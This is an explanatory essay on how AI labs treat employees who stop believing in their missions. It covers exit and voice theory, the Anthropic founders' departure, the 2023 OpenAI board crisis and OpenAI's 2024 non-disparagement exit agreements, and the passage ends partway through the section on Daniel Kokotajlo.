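# How AI labs and AI safety nonprofits treat staff who stop believing in the mission

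## What it means to stop believing the mission, and what can follow

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A much smaller group of nonprofits is concerned with the risks of these models. Many of these organisations have a mission, a purpose beyond profit that they state in public and ask their staff to share. The mission is usually to make sure that very powerful AI turns out well for humanity, or to prevent a catastrophe. Some staff later come to doubt it. Since 2015, such doubters have argued with their managers, signed open letters, resigned, talked to the press and founded rival companies, while an unknown number have said nothing.

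What happens to staff who stop believing in the mission matters to people who will never work at a lab. To judge how dangerous a model is, outsiders need to know what the developer's internal tests found, which incidents occurred, and how managers decided that the model was safe enough to release. Labs publish some of this in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, but each lab chooses what to include. The staff know much of the rest. Contented employees have little reason to share it, so outsiders depend a good deal on discontented ones, and on how much those employees stand to lose by speaking.

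### What the missions ask of staff

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It says its primary fiduciary duty, the legal term for an obligation to put someone else's interests first, is to humanity. It also says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project", typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

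Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its stockholders' returns against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

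Both statements are broad, and both companies have reworded them. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the software developer Willison (2026) traced the wording in OpenAI's tax filings and found that the company deleted almost all of it in 2024, leaving one sentence that doesn't mention safety. Gioino (2026), reporting for Fortune, connected the change with OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company and with worries that it would now give safety less weight. The remaining sentence is nearly the same as the mission sentence in OpenAI's Charter, which never mentioned safety either because OpenAI put its safety commitments in the principles below it, so the deletion is somewhat less dramatic than it sounds. An employee who joined because of the longer version can still point to the change. Anthropic's wording has changed less. A companion note by Willison (2026) quotes the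 company's 2021 certificate of incorporation, which gave the goal as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), experts say that Anthropic's governance gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Until then, and perhaps even then, an employee who thinks the leaders have abandoned a mission this broad has no agreed standard for showing it, because the leaders can always reply that they interpret the mission statement differently.

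Labs recruit for belief in the mission partly because it helps staff coordinate. In *Shape how AI meets the world*, its page for job applicants, Anthropic calls the mission the "final arbiter in our decisions" and credits it with letting staff act quickly together when competing goals would otherwise divide them. Belief also matters financially, because a lab that says it would give up revenue for safety needs staff who would accept the loss. Similarly, OpenAI's promise to stop competing would achieve little if its engineers then left for a company that was still competing.

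Anthropic tests candidates' commitment to its mission in a culture interview, which every candidate has with an employee nominated by colleagues, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that might reduce revenue, and a former employee explained that the company suggests questions but doesn't fully script them. Two former employees said the safety question was added later. A source also told Axios that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had questioned whether newer staff were joining for the right reasons.

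All of this comes from unnamed people, but an interview that rewards conviction clearly selects partly for conviction and partly for skill in expressing it. One applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching or for mock interviews with engineers from top AI companies. Some recruits may therefore start the job having already claimed to believe more than they do.

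### Three things a person can doubt

To say that someone "stopped believing" is to run together at least three changes of mind.

A person can doubt the mission's premise, either that very powerful AI is near or that it is dangerous. An engineer might join a lab because she expects advanced models to escape human control, then conclude after three years of building them that they are ordinary products with faults that ordinary regulation can handle. She may do her job as well as before, but she has lost her reason for treating it as more than a job.

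A researcher may accept everything her employer says about the risks of AI and still doubt its strategy. OpenAI's claim that it must be at the cutting edge and Anthropic's hope of a "race to the top", in which developers compete to build the safest systems, both assume that the world is better off if a careful lab is at the front. She may conclude instead that one more fast competitor pushes all the others to move faster.

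Staff can also stop believing in their leaders' good faith without giving up their other beliefs about AI. Suppose a lab has promised to finish a certain safety test before every release, and a member of the testing team watches managers ship a model with the test half done because a rival is about to launch. He still thinks that AI is dangerous and that a careful lab should lead, but he no longer thinks his own lab is careful.

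A person may leave because they believe in the mission more strongly than the leaders do. For example, a hypothetical OpenAI employee might take literally the company's promise to assist a safer rival, and think that some rival has met the condition. She would then have to ask the leaders to halt the company's main business. If they refused, she would conclude that they had given up the mission and might resign to stay true to it. To outsiders, her departure would look the same as that of an engineer who left because he decided the danger was never real. The word "doubter" has to cover both people, who can be told apart only by their reasons for leaving.

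The reason someone stops believing also affects what outsiders can learn from them. Someone who now thinks the danger is slight sees nothing to warn about. A critic of the strategy can argue entirely from public facts, since the race is no secret. But people who distrust the leaders usually do so because of particular events, such as the skipped test, that outsiders don't know about and employers most want to keep private. These people therefore have the most to tell outsiders and are likely to face the most resistance if they try.

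### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual framework for what such people do next comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how customers and members respond when a firm or an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit is generally easy for people who have somewhere else to go, but management learns from it only that something is wrong, not what. Voice takes time, effort and sometimes money, and in a workplace it also uses up goodwill, but it lets people explain the problem.

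Hirschman's main observation was that easy exit weakens voice. People with a good alternative have less reason to complain. The first to leave also tend to be those who care most about quality, and they would have complained most effectively. He noticed this pattern in Nigeria, where the railways kept performing badly despite competition from trucks. The shippers who might have complained had switched to trucks, and the state-backed railway could survive losing them. Parents who move their children from a bad public school to a private one have the same effect on the school they leave.

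Skilled AI researchers can leave a lab very easily because rival labs compete for them. On Hirschman's account, we would expect many of them to leave without much argument. But being able to leave also gives them leverage when they complain, because managers can safely ignore an employee who has nowhere to go. Speaking up is most effective when employees can leave but are reluctant to.

Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that keeps members in an organization longer than their alternatives would justify. While they stay, they have a motive to try to put things right, and a threat to resign carries more weight from someone whose attachment nobody questions. But attachment can also make people slow to notice decline. Hirschman thought this especially likely where members had given up a lot to join, though he added that such members might fight harder once they did notice. Hiring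 for conviction creates this kind of loyalty, so it may produce determined critics, people who notice problems years late, or people who notice late and then become determined critics.

Hirschman argued that full exit is impossible where an organisation's output affects everybody. A citizen who gives up on a bad foreign policy still lives with its effects, unlike a customer who gives up a bad brand of toothpaste. This fits AI labs unusually well. A researcher who quits because she thinks her lab's models are dangerous still lives in a world that contains them, which gives her a reason to stay and argue or, if she leaves, to keep arguing from outside.

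Hirschman knew how the first of these can go wrong. He discussed an account of officials who opposed the Vietnam war from within the Johnson administration. Their colleagues treated them as the official doubters, listened politely, and discounted in advance whatever they said. Speaking eased the doubters' consciences, and the policy continued. "Absorbed dissent" here means criticism that an organisation tolerates or even endorses, whether or not it changes any decision. It includes the case in which senior colleagues at Anthropic endorsed Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026.

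Employees have few formal ways to influence a company's direction. Under the structure Anthropic described before its listing, employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of stock that carries votes only on certain limited matters. An independent trust elects a majority of the board, and a single share owned by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. An employee who wants the company to change course will therefore have to rely mostly on persuasion.

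### What an average hides when doubters leave

If persuasion fails and the doubters leave, the average conviction of those who remain can rise even if none of them becomes more convinced. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested in a short essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), that this is why some groups seem to hold their beliefs more fiercely after an embarrassing failure. His explanation is simpler than the conventional one, which is that people who have sacrificed a great deal for a belief cannot bear to give it up. The title refers to a method physicists use to cool a cloud of atoms. They hold the cloud in a trap from which only the fastest atoms can escape. Each escaping atom takes more than its share of energy with it, so the average energy of the rest falls even if none of them slows down.

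For example, ten employees might each rate from 0 to 100 how confident they are that advanced AI is as dangerous as their lab's mission assumes.

| Who is on the staff | Individual confidence | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 50, 40, 25 | 70 |
| The three least confident have left | 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 75, 70 | about 84 |
| The three most confident have left instead | 85, 80, 75, 70, 50, 40, 25 | about 61 |

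When the three least confident staff leave, average confidence rises by nearly 14 points, even though nobody has changed their mind. This effect can be called selection by exit. A manager who compares two staff surveys taken a year apart might report that confidence in the mission is growing, but the surveys would cover two different sets of people. Following the same individuals, or surveying those who left as well, would avoid this mistake.

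Departures can also affect those who stay. The employee at 70 used to sit at the average, and her nine colleagues also averaged 70, so office conversation pulled her in no particular direction. Her six remaining colleagues average about 86, and she is now the office sceptic. If she leaves too, the employee at 75 becomes the sceptic. If she stays, she hears arguments mostly from one side and may actually begin to change her mind. Yudkowsky described both steps and concluded that a group should not eject a dissenter until well after it feels justified in doing so.

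The last row of the table varies his argument. Here the people most convinced of the danger leave, perhaps because they think the leaders take it too lightly. The average drops to 61, again without anyone changing their mind, so the staff as a whole are less worried about the lab's own product. Departures can therefore raise or lower the average, depending on what the people who left doubted.

The essay is weak evidence about real groups. Its examples are a cult member who left when a flying saucer failed to arrive, a split among the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, and a mailing list from which libertarians withdrew after a small faction insulted them. Even the effect Yudkowsky set out to explain is in doubt. In a comment on the essay, Paul Crowley cited a 2011 article by Vaughan Bell, who reported that later studies of failed prophecies had found no increased drive for converts and,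 in most groups, only minor adjustments of belief. The arithmetic still holds because it depends only on who leaves, but how much it explains in any actual lab is an empirical question.

A group can also benefit from losing its sceptics. Yudkowsky himself cited the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a science makes real progress once its members stop defending their foundations to outsiders. Another reader pointed out that excluding dissenters speeds up a group's progress even when it is pursuing the wrong thing. A lab that hires for conviction is betting that it is pursuing the right thing, and it is least likely to keep the people best placed to tell it otherwise.

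### Who speaks depends on who has spoken

Many doubters stay and say nothing, and some profess a confidence they do not have. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, in which people respond to social pressure by publicly stating views they do not privately hold. The coached job candidate may be doing it before the first day of work. Where it is common, no one can tell what people believe from what they say, and each doubter may think they are alone.

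The sociologist Mark Granovetter offered a model of how such a silence breaks in a 1978 paper on collective behaviour. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter used the example of a hypothetical riot, but the same reasoning applies to criticism at work. In the table below, all ten employees in each office privately have the same doubt, and only their thresholds differ. Someone with threshold 0 speaks unprompted, while someone with threshold 5 waits for five others to speak.

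| Office | Thresholds | How many speak | How many speak if one silent person with the lowest threshold speaks early |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 | nobody is silent |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1 | 2 |

In office A, the first person speaks, which prompts the second, and those two prompt the third, until all ten have spoken. Office B differs in only one person's threshold, but nobody there has a threshold of 1, so the process stops after the first person speaks. If one of the two people who were waiting for two others speaks anyway, all ten end up speaking. In office C, the same act of courage raises the number of critics from one to two, and nobody else speaks.

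At both B and C, more than one employee in ten has a problem with the lab, but an observer who visits beforehand sees only one critic and nine colleagues who seem content. The observer also can't confidently predict what would happen if a second critic spoke up. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part. An anonymous poll would measure discontent better than observation, since respondents don't have to wait for others to speak first.

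If the person with threshold 0 leaves office A, nobody speaks, although the other nine still have the doubt. A lab that loses its one reliably outspoken employee may therefore lose the criticism of all ten, and Hirschman's argument suggests that this employee is likely to leave first. Yudkowsky made a related suggestion about online forums, that an articulate contrarian makes milder disagreement look reasonable. A commenter on the essay was reasonably unsure, since a lone contrarian may instead become the person nobody wants to resemble. In the model, the first speaker brings the others closer to speaking only if nothing bad happens to that speaker. If managers punish the first critic, thresholds rise, and an office like A can turn into one like C.

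People's thresholds are invisible until they act, so the model can explain almost any outcome afterwards but predict few beforehand. It is mainly useful for showing that people who stay quiet don't necessarily agree.

### The price of leaving and of speaking

Money is one thing that raises thresholds. Frontier labs pay their staff partly in shares or rights to shares, which vest gradually as employees stay. A common schedule in American technology companies runs for four years with a one-year "cliff". If a recruit with a grant worth $1.2 million leaves after eleven months, she gets none of it. On her first anniversary a quarter of the grant vests, or $300,000, and from then on $25,000 vests every month. If she resigns after thirty months, she keeps $750,000 and forfeits $450,000. If the share price has tripled by then, the forfeited part is worth $1.35 million. Companies also tend to make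 new grants along the way, so she may always have unvested shares to lose by leaving.

Employees own their vested shares, but in a private company they can usually sell them only when the company allows it, so they depend on its goodwill even after they leave. Until 2024, this dependence gave OpenAI leverage to enforce exit agreements that forbade criticism.

A stock market listing loosens that hold but creates another. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). The company's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion between them (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though early recruits surely hold far more than recent ones. A tenth of that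 average is $4.4 million, enough that most people could afford to resign over a principle. But the value of the remaining nine tenths depends on the share price, so anyone who holds them has a financial reason to keep quiet about a safety problem, even after leaving the company.

For people who joined out of conviction, the calculation may also be moral. Anthropic offers to match employees' donations of equity one for one, up to a quarter of their grant. Someone who plans to give away most of her shares can sincerely tell herself that resigning before they vest would take money from the causes she joined to serve.

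Contracts are a more direct deterrent to speaking out. A confidentiality agreement forbids staff to disclose the company's internal information, and it normally continues to apply after they leave. A non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the company, even on the basis of publicly known facts. The law makes exceptions for some disclosures, but an employee has to know about them and be willing to rely on them against an employer with far more lawyers. Without a non-disparagement clause, the member of the testing team who saw the unfinished safety test is free to say publicly that he no longer trusts the leadership, but his confidentiality agreement may still prevent him from mentioning the test, which would leave the public unable to check whether his distrust is justified.

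## OpenAI from 2020 to 2023: the founders of Anthropic leave, and staff side with Sam Altman

Twice in three years, senior people at OpenAI decided they could not trust its chief executive, Sam Altman, to carry out the mission. One group left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. In November 2023, four members of the board dismissed him. He returned within five days because nearly every employee had threatened to quit unless he was reinstated.

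Both groups doubted Altman's good faith, but neither thought that advanced AI was far off or harmless. Many of their reasons became public only years later, through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who had paid for most of OpenAI's early work, accused Altman of betraying its nonprofit purpose. The case went to trial in 2026.

### A friendly farewell and less friendly explanations

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, became vice president of research and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. His sister Daniela was vice president of safety and policy. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that he was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" to start a project that would probably do more research and less product development. Altman said he looked forward to a collaborative relationship. Amodei had told a staff meeting that he was proud of their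 work and that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI. The announcement gave no sign that there had been a quarrel.

Amodei has become blunter since. Fortune (2023) reported that he left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said his group had been among the first to recognise that AI systems improve at all kinds of tasks when developers add data and computation. But according to The Decoder, he has also said that he left because he had lost trust in the leaders' sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. In June 2026, Business Today (2026) quoted him asking "why argue with someone when you don't have the same vision" and don't trust them. He thought it was better for each side to do its own thing, which in Hirschman's terms is a defence of exit over voice.

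Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic for a 2026 article that To Vima republished. They found that Anthropic's founders had left over power and credit as well as safety. Much of the conflict concerned Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei later kept Brockman off the language-model project, complained that Altman underplayed his contributions, and was angry that he had been left out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

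Altman made Dario Amodei a vice president in 2019 and told the board that Amodei had agreed not to "denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". A few months later, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it and called in the executive he had named as his source. She said she had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having made the accusation. When Altman asked Amodei to stay at the end of 2020, Amodei replied that he would report only to the board and could not work with Brockman.

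Sutskever described similar terms in an October 2025 deposition in Musk's case. He understood that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He did not know the exact conditions, but he thought them unfair and blamed Altman for not rejecting them outright.

Safety and rivalry are hard to separate here, because the Amodeis thought OpenAI might build something capable of devastating civilisation. Hao (2025) writes in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, that Dario objected to Altman's lack of transparency about a deal with Microsoft and to his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. These would be ordinary complaints about a boss at another company, but Amodei thought such behaviour could endanger humanity. Anyone who believes that will treat a broken promise about who runs a project as a safety problem, but the belief also gives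 an ambitious executive a respectable reason to want more power.

The episodes support both explanations. The Obama meeting had nothing to do with safety. But Amodei had already considered quitting in 2017, when Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei thought this was tantamount to treason. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he also wrote a memo that distinguished companies serving the market from companies serving the public good, and recommended a mix of 25% market and 75% public good. That is a disagreement about strategy, whatever else was going on. His later statements are somewhat less reliable because Anthropic now presents itself to customers as the healthy alternative to OpenAI. The 2020 farewell is also less reliable, because both sides had reason to be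 polite.

### What OpenAI lost

Nearly a dozen employees left with the Amodeis, including Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work, and Chris Olah, who studied what happens inside neural networks. They lost little by leaving, because Anthropic soon raised billions of dollars from investors including Google and Amazon.

OpenAI was able to refill its safety group by hiring more people who worried about catastrophe. Hao describes a surge of interest in AI safety within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. AI safety funding from donors linked to the movement passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years. The movement's online forums encouraged members to take jobs at the labs that seemed most in need of watchdogs.

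But the new recruits did not have Dario Amodei's standing. He had reported directly to Altman and could keep a co-founder off the company's most important project, and Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had sat on the board. If whether people criticise depends on who has already spoken, as in the threshold model, losing several senior critics at once may also have silenced colleagues who would have followed them. Nobody surveyed the staff, so this is a guess. OpenAI's remaining sceptics also now had Anthropic as an obvious place to go.

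Distrust of Altman continued after the departures, and by 2023 Sutskever shared it. He cited Altman's handling of the Amodeis as one example, even though Amodei had once wanted to keep Sutskever from running the lab.

### A director criticises the company

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company and could dismiss the chief executive. By autumn 2023 its six members were Altman; Brockman; Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

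That October Toner and two co-authors published a paper, *Decoding Intentions*, on how governments and AI companies can make their promises believable. One passage compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, saying that Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude while the release of ChatGPT had prompted competitors to hurry. The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded Toner and told colleagues that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while a federal regulator was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

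Sutskever also objected to the article. He said in his deposition that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed with Altman whether to ask Toner to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea, weeks before he and Toner voted to remove Altman.

*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Altman answered the wider charge by saying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

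OpenAI had told the public that its primary duty was to humanity, and its directors were supposed to judge whether the managers were keeping to that. It therefore had less reason than most companies to object when a director praised a competitor in print. Toner had also used only public facts. If a director could lose her seat even for that, the board's independence depended a good deal on how much criticism the chief executive would accept.

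### Five days in November

Toner testified that the removal began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. He had been thinking about it for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and had discussed it at length with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In his deposition, he said he had waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several directors left the board.

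The three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page document, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear".

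On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as the board's chair. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that day, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, resigned that night.

Over the weekend the directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. Sutskever testified that the directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, and Toner seemed to him the most supportive director. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Anthropic's leaders first expressed "excitement" but also saw practical obstacles. The talks soon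 ended.

OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. This is a coherent position for a director whose first duty is to humanity. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he did not think this was such a case. The staff took the remark to mean that the directors were prepared to let their employer collapse, and they quoted it in their letter to the board.

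By Sunday Altman was back at headquarters to negotiate, but the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them.

The staff letter appeared on Monday. Its signatories said they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees" (South China Morning Post, *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). They threatened to move to Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. About 500 people had signed at the outset and more than 700 by the afternoon (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023). By the end of the day the count was 747 out of 770, or 97%, according to people with direct knowledge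 (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

Sutskever signed too, and publicly apologised for his part in the removal. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the company agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board.

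### Why almost everyone signed

Many employees wanted Altman back. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that "this is not a civil war". The directors would not explain their decision, so employees had almost nothing to weigh against Altman's record. Sutskever had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way". He later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. An employee with no strong opinion of Altman could have signed just because the directors seemed incompetent.

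Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier in the year. Without Altman, the sale would probably have collapsed. Thrive was also leading the investors' effort to bring him back. But a mass move to Microsoft would have made the OpenAI shares nearly worthless, so the pending sale gave employees a reason to threaten to leave but not to actually leave. They would gain from the sale only if the directors believed the threat and gave in.

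The employees also risked little by threatening to resign. They wrote in the letter that they "may choose to" do so, and Microsoft had a job waiting for each of them. Business Insider later quoted an employee who said that nobody had wanted to go there.

Fear that the company would collapse probably best explains the last few hundred signatures. Once 500 people had threatened to leave, a colleague who distrusted Altman could no longer choose a better leader without losing the company. Sutskever gave this reason at the trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. In his deposition he said he had not been worried about losing his shares, which he valued at about $7 billion by 2026, according to ABC7 News.

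Some staff felt pressure to sign. The Irish Times reported that employees pressed Sutskever all weekend to change sides. Business Insider wrote that longtime employees with large shareholdings had drafted the letter and called colleagues late on Sunday night, and that one employee described peer pressure. By Monday evening only 23 people had not signed, so holdouts were easy to notice. Toner said in a podcast in May 2024 that staff had been led to believe they had only two options, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company, and that some feared Altman would retaliate because they had seen him do so before. She had lost her board seat in the dispute, so she is not a neutral witness. Taylor, by then the board's chair, answered that he was disappointed she kept returning to the subject.

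Nobody can now say how many people signed for each reason. But Altman's two best-informed critics both signed. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against him, and Sutskever had written it up. Fortune (2025), citing Hao's reporting, quoted Murati as telling staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". The letter is therefore good evidence that employees wanted OpenAI to survive and thought the board had behaved badly, but not that they trusted Altman with the mission.

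### Was it about safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because it had stopped trusting him, not because it worried about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily and without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. Altman rejoined the board, and OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

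Altman testified in 2026, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that there were probably times in his life when he had not told the truth, and said he had heard people call him a liar, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

Altman's former colleagues described his faults as habitual. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati testified that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Toner spoke of a pattern in "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

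A part-time board learns about safety mostly from what the chief executive tells it, so trust and safety are not as separate as OpenAI's summary makes them sound. If the directors cannot believe him, they don't know whether the products are safe, even when they have no particular danger in mind. Toner said in her podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. So WilmerHale may be right that no dangerous product led to the dismissal, but the directors may still have been acting on a safety concern.

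Part of the evidence is weak, however. In his document, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about a safety review for the model GPT-4 Turbo. The review would have gone through the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft shared. In his deposition, Sutskever admitted that he had never asked Kwon. He also did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

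### What outsiders learned, and when

The public learned nothing about safety when the Amodeis left. Even the later accounts of the split are mostly about people and promises, and include no test result or incident involving a model. The 2023 conflict eventually produced more specific information.

| What happened | When | When the public learned of it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board beforehand | November 2022 | May 2024 | Toner's podcast interview |
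| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval | Late 2022 | June 2024 | A former employee, in the New York Times |
| Sutskever accused Altman of lying about the GPT-4 Turbo review | Autumn 2023 | 2025 | Press reports, then Sutskever's deposition |

According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Toner said again at the trial that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. The test in India was one of the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.

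Each item would have been more useful in November 2023, when employees were deciding whether to back Altman and governments were deciding how far to rely on the labs' own safety procedures. The directors knew about ChatGPT's release and the test in India, and had Sutskever's document, but disclosed none of it. Sutskever did not publish the document even after he left OpenAI in May 2024. It became evidence in court because Musk, who by then owned a competing AI company, sued.

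## OpenAI in 2024: exit agreements that forbade criticism

Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised the company in public while its board and staff were fighting over Altman in November 2023. He had left before any of his equity vested and had never signed an exit agreement. Most other former employees probably had. The agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to reveal that restriction. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, counted more than 500 people who might have signed one. Hardly anyone knew about these terms until May 2024, so outsiders could easily have taken former employees' silence for satisfaction.

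### What a leaver had to sign

When OpenAI hired someone, it gave them much of their pay as units that entitled the holder to a share of future profits. The paperwork for these units said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose all their units, including vested ones. Few recruits seem to have given this line much thought. In a general release, a departing employee normally promises not to sue over anything that happened at work.

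The release that OpenAI sent to departing staff went much further. It required them to keep its terms secret "now and forever". It also barred them from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and from interfering with its relationships with employees, suppliers and investors. Unlike a defamatory statement, a disparaging one can be true. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur. In return, departing staff kept equity they had already earned.

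Departing employees also had little time to decide. In two cases that the news site Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the original paperwork allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI repeated that it required a signature within seven days. It told another, who wanted two more weeks, that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

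Most people signed. One man refused and hired a lawyer, and OpenAI then changed the threat. Its new documents said that if he didn't sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales OpenAI organised for holders of its equity. Someone with $2 million in units would then still own them but might be unable to sell any for years. The company could also truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

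The incorporation documents of the company that held the equity let OpenAI decide who could sell, and let it reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company".

A court probably would not have enforced all of this. A former employee who had signed and later worked at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, commented on the LessWrong post that, according to recent legal advice, the agreement was probably unenforceable. Jacob Hilton, another researcher who had signed, argued that OpenAI would have looked extremely bad if it had tried to enforce the agreement, so the real effect depended on how constrained each person felt. That seems right, but someone with most of their savings in one company's units has a strong reason not to test the agreement in court.

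### Daniel Kokotajlo refuses

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, the rules and institutions that should apply to advanced AI. He resigned in April 2024 because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He still believed that AGI was coming and that it was dangerous.

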